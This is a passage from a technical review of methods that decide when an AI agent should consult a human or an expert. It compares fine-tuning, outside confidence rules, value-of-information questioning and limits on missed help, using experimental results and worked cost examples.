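The measurements fit this explanation. Before training, the models' choices on most questions hardly changed as consulting went from clearly worse than answering to clearly better. After training, the models more often switched to consulting, and did so closer to the point where it became the better choice.

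Part of the improvement did not come from reading the terms. In one control experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on prompts with the wrong terms, which gave no guidance about the right choice. Regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% when the terms were correct, probably because the model learned to consult less in general. That habit is harmful when consulting becomes more attractive. When the deduction applied to the model's own answers instead, the control model's regret was about 0.10 points higher than before training.

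Training can also fail in conditions it didn't cover. When the penalty for waiting was higher than any used in training, SmolLM3-3B's regret was 0.031 to 0.095 points higher than before training. An agent trained for users with a little time to spare could therefore get worse at deciding when to interrupt a very busy user.

### Taking the choice away from the model

You et al. also tested an outside rule on trivia questions. Eight small models answered 2,000 questions, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, served as the expert. The expert had been right on 64% of earlier questions, so when consulting it carried a penalty, the rule used the expert's answer if the small model's confidence was below 0.64 minus the penalty. The small models' and the expert's answers stayed fixed, so any change in the score came from choosing between them.

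The rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models' own choices, averaged over 18 conditions. It also avoided the drop in the accuracy of models' own answers that came from putting the expected scores in the prompt.

The researchers then replaced the confidence in each answer with each model's overall accuracy on earlier questions. Under any given terms, the rule now consulted the expert on every question or on none. It did at least as well as the rule that used the confidence in each answer, with gains of 0.185 to 0.276 points.

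The small models' confidence in individual answers therefore didn't help this rule. Self-knowledge accounted for most of the saving in the hotel example, but the trivia test gave it less chance to help. In 7 of the 18 conditions, the fee alone determined the choice for every question, and one of the eight models reported the same confidence every time. The rule also treated the expert as 64% accurate on every question, although questions that are hard for a small model are probably harder for a large one too.

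A record of past results can therefore prevent much of the wasteful asking by models with little self-knowledge, but an agent can't use it to identify which of its current requests is doubtful.

### Working out what each question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, divided the work differently. A language model estimates the probabilities, and a formula decides whether to ask:

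1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. The formula finds the action with the highest expected value.
3. The model writes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
4. For each question, the model predicts how likely each answer is and how it would change the probabilities.
5. The formula averages the value of the best action after each answer, then subtracts the value of acting now and the price of the question.
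6. If the best question has a value above zero, the agent asks it and repeats the process with the answer. Otherwise it acts.

This is the expected myopic gain of Cohn and colleagues, with a language model supplying the probabilities. Suppose a medical assistant thinks a patient has disease A with probability 50%, B with 30% and C with 20%, and a correct diagnosis is worth 10. Choosing A now is worth 5 on average. If only A causes a fever, asking about fever has a 50% chance of confirming A, which is worth 10. Otherwise, B becomes the best guess at 60%, which is worth 6. The average is 8, so the question is worth 3. In a guessing game where a correct answer is worth only 1, the same question would be worth 0.3. If asking carries a penalty of 0.5, the agent should ask in the first case but not in the second.

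The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The tasks were guessing an animal (worth 1 point), diagnosing a disease (worth 10 points), recommending flights, and shopping online from vague requests. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide, and asking until the model's confidence reached a threshold tuned for the task. They report that the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

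The method adjusted the number of questions to the penalty for asking and to the stakes, largely in line with the asking rule. When the penalty per question rose from 0.01 to 0.05 points, Gemini cut its questions from 8.5 to 4.2 per animal, but only from 7.6 to 7.0 per diagnosis. When choosing flights, GPT-4.1 did as well with an average of 1.5 questions as when it always asked four.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The largest reported lead, 1.36 points, is for Gemini's combined score on animals and diagnoses at a penalty of 0.05. Another table in the paper implies a lead of only 0.26 over the best alternative for the same model, tasks and penalty. In online shopping, the method stayed within 0.02 points of the best alternative.

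The formula did worse than simpler rules when the penalty for asking was higher. On the same animals and diagnoses, it scored 1.38 at a penalty of 0.10, compared with 2.28 for the best confidence threshold. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. The formula still depends on how well the model judges its own uncertainty. If the model's probabilities were accurate, an agent that asked only when the expected gain exceeded the penalty would do no worse on average than one that never asked. Unless the result was due to chance, Gemini must have overestimated how much the answers would help.

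An agent can also learn what the user wants by acting, because the user may correct it afterward. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this when comparing asking with acting. It reports that its method achieved greater task success with fewer questions than several alternatives, including fine-tuning a model to ask clarifying questions.

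### Limiting how much useful help the agent misses

The methods so far need a penalty for each question. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, replace the penalty with a limit on missed cases. The agent should ask as little as possible while failing to ask in at most a chosen share of the cases where help would have improved its output. They prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the probability that help would improve the output is above some threshold.

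An agent that doesn't ask never learns whether help would have been useful. The method therefore scores each case by how likely help is to be useful, asks whenever the score is above a threshold, and also asks about a random few of the cases below it. Suppose the agent is allowed to miss 20% of the cases where help would be useful, and asks at random in 10% of the low-scoring cases. With a typical setting, the threshold rises by 0.002 each time help proves useful in a case above it, and falls by 0.07 each time help proves useful in a case below it. The decrease is much larger because the agent discovers only one in ten of the low-scoring cases where help would have been useful.

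The researchers tested three models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. The help consisted of extra clinical evidence, database queries, details of the home, or guidance from a stronger model, so no person had to answer. On their own, the models were bad at choosing when to ask for help. Qwen-2.5-7B requested more evidence in 23% of diagnoses and missed 71% of the cases where the evidence would have corrected a mistake. Asking at random at the same rate would have missed 77%. Gemini-2.5-Flash asked for guidance on 65% of the mathematics problems, although guidance would have corrected its answer on only 4%.

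The method then had to miss useful help no more often than each model had on its own. With a score learned from the text of the request, it asked less often than the model in all 12 combinations of model and task. Results were erratic when it used the model's stated confidence instead, and it sometimes asked more often than the model had. The text of the requests therefore contained information about when help would be useful that the models' stated confidence didn't capture.

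These comparisons set an easy target where the model had done badly, such as in diagnosis, where it missed 71% of the cases in which help would have been useful. The formal guarantee is also weak over short periods. With settings typical of the experiments and 95% certainty, it allows the missed share to exceed the target by up to 69 percentage points after 1,000 such cases, and by up to 6 points after 100,000. In the experiments, the missed share approached its target much faster than the guarantee requires.

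A target can also waste money. Suppose the hotel user is always right. If the agent asks about the 30 doubtful bookings, it misses 12% of the mistakes that the user could have corrected. To miss at most 5%, it must also ask about 42 of the clear bookings, and each of those questions costs $2 but saves only 50 cents. Every missed correction counts equally towards the target, so an organisation would need a stricter target for expensive rooms.

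The target also doesn't account for the harm that help can do. Qwen's diagnostic accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.9% with extra evidence. The evidence corrected 10.6% of its diagnoses, so it must have turned about 11.1% from right to wrong, but only missed corrections count towards the limit.

### What each remedy needs to know

| Remedy | Price and stakes | Human's accuracy | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
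| Training on worked calculations | Stated | Taken to be perfect | Stated for each case |
| Training on expected scores | Stated | Stated | Judged by the model |
| Outside rule | Stated | Stated | Measured on past cases |
| Value of information | Stated | Implied by the model's predictions of the user's answers | Estimated by the model |
| Limit on missed help | Replaced by a target | Learned from feedback | Learned from feedback |

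An outside rule based on wrong figures can raise costs. In the 100 hotel bookings, suppose the rule is based on a 2% chance of error after the user answers, when the true chance is 12%. The agent then asks about the 20 moderately doubtful bookings. Asking costs an average of $8 per booking, including the user's mistakes, while acting without asking would cost $5, so the error adds $60 in total. Using 12% when the true chance is 2% adds $40. Using $2 as the cost of a question when it really costs the user $5 adds only $20.

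More past runs give better estimates, but with diminishing returns. Shaikh proves an upper bound on the extra loss from using estimated probabilities. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of past runs with known outcomes, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

Kiyani and colleagues' method needs no stated accuracies, but someone has to judge whether each answer helped. In most of their experiments, this was easy because the right answer was known. They suggest that when help is reliable, any change in the agent's output can count as an improvement. With an unreliable human, that shortcut would lead the agent to value answers that made its work worse.

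### When the human tires

A fixed estimate of a person's accuracy goes out of date during a long session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared a fixed rule for handing images to a person with one that adapts as the person's accuracy changes. The people were simulated, but their accuracy changed over a session as it had for three real annotators. The adaptive rule was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance.

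Most of the gain came from knowing how accuracy usually changes over a session. For the annotator with the largest simulated gain, the adaptive rule was still 3.0 points better without feedback on their answers. Feedback mattered more when accuracy fell unexpectedly, adding as much as 0.6 points. An agent could therefore benefit just from asking less at the times of day when people usually make more mistakes.

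In this experiment, the person's accuracy depended only on time, so asking less didn't prevent fatigue. Zhang and colleagues, however, trained a system that accounts for how its own questions tire the expert. It learned from a range of fatigue patterns and didn't need to be fitted to each new expert.

Kiyani and colleagues' method doesn't necessarily ask a tired person less often. Suppose fatigue halves the chance that the person corrects a mistake, equally in every kind of case. Asking then helps half as often, but the same threshold still misses the same share of the cases where asking would help, so the agent keeps asking just as often. Under the asking rule, it should ask less often, because each question now does half as much good on average.

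Its random questions would solve a different problem, which Mou and colleagues point out. A system that has stopped consulting a tired person gets no feedback about them, so it can't notice when they have recovered. Asking an occasional question may be the only way to find out, even if that question looks wasteful by itself.
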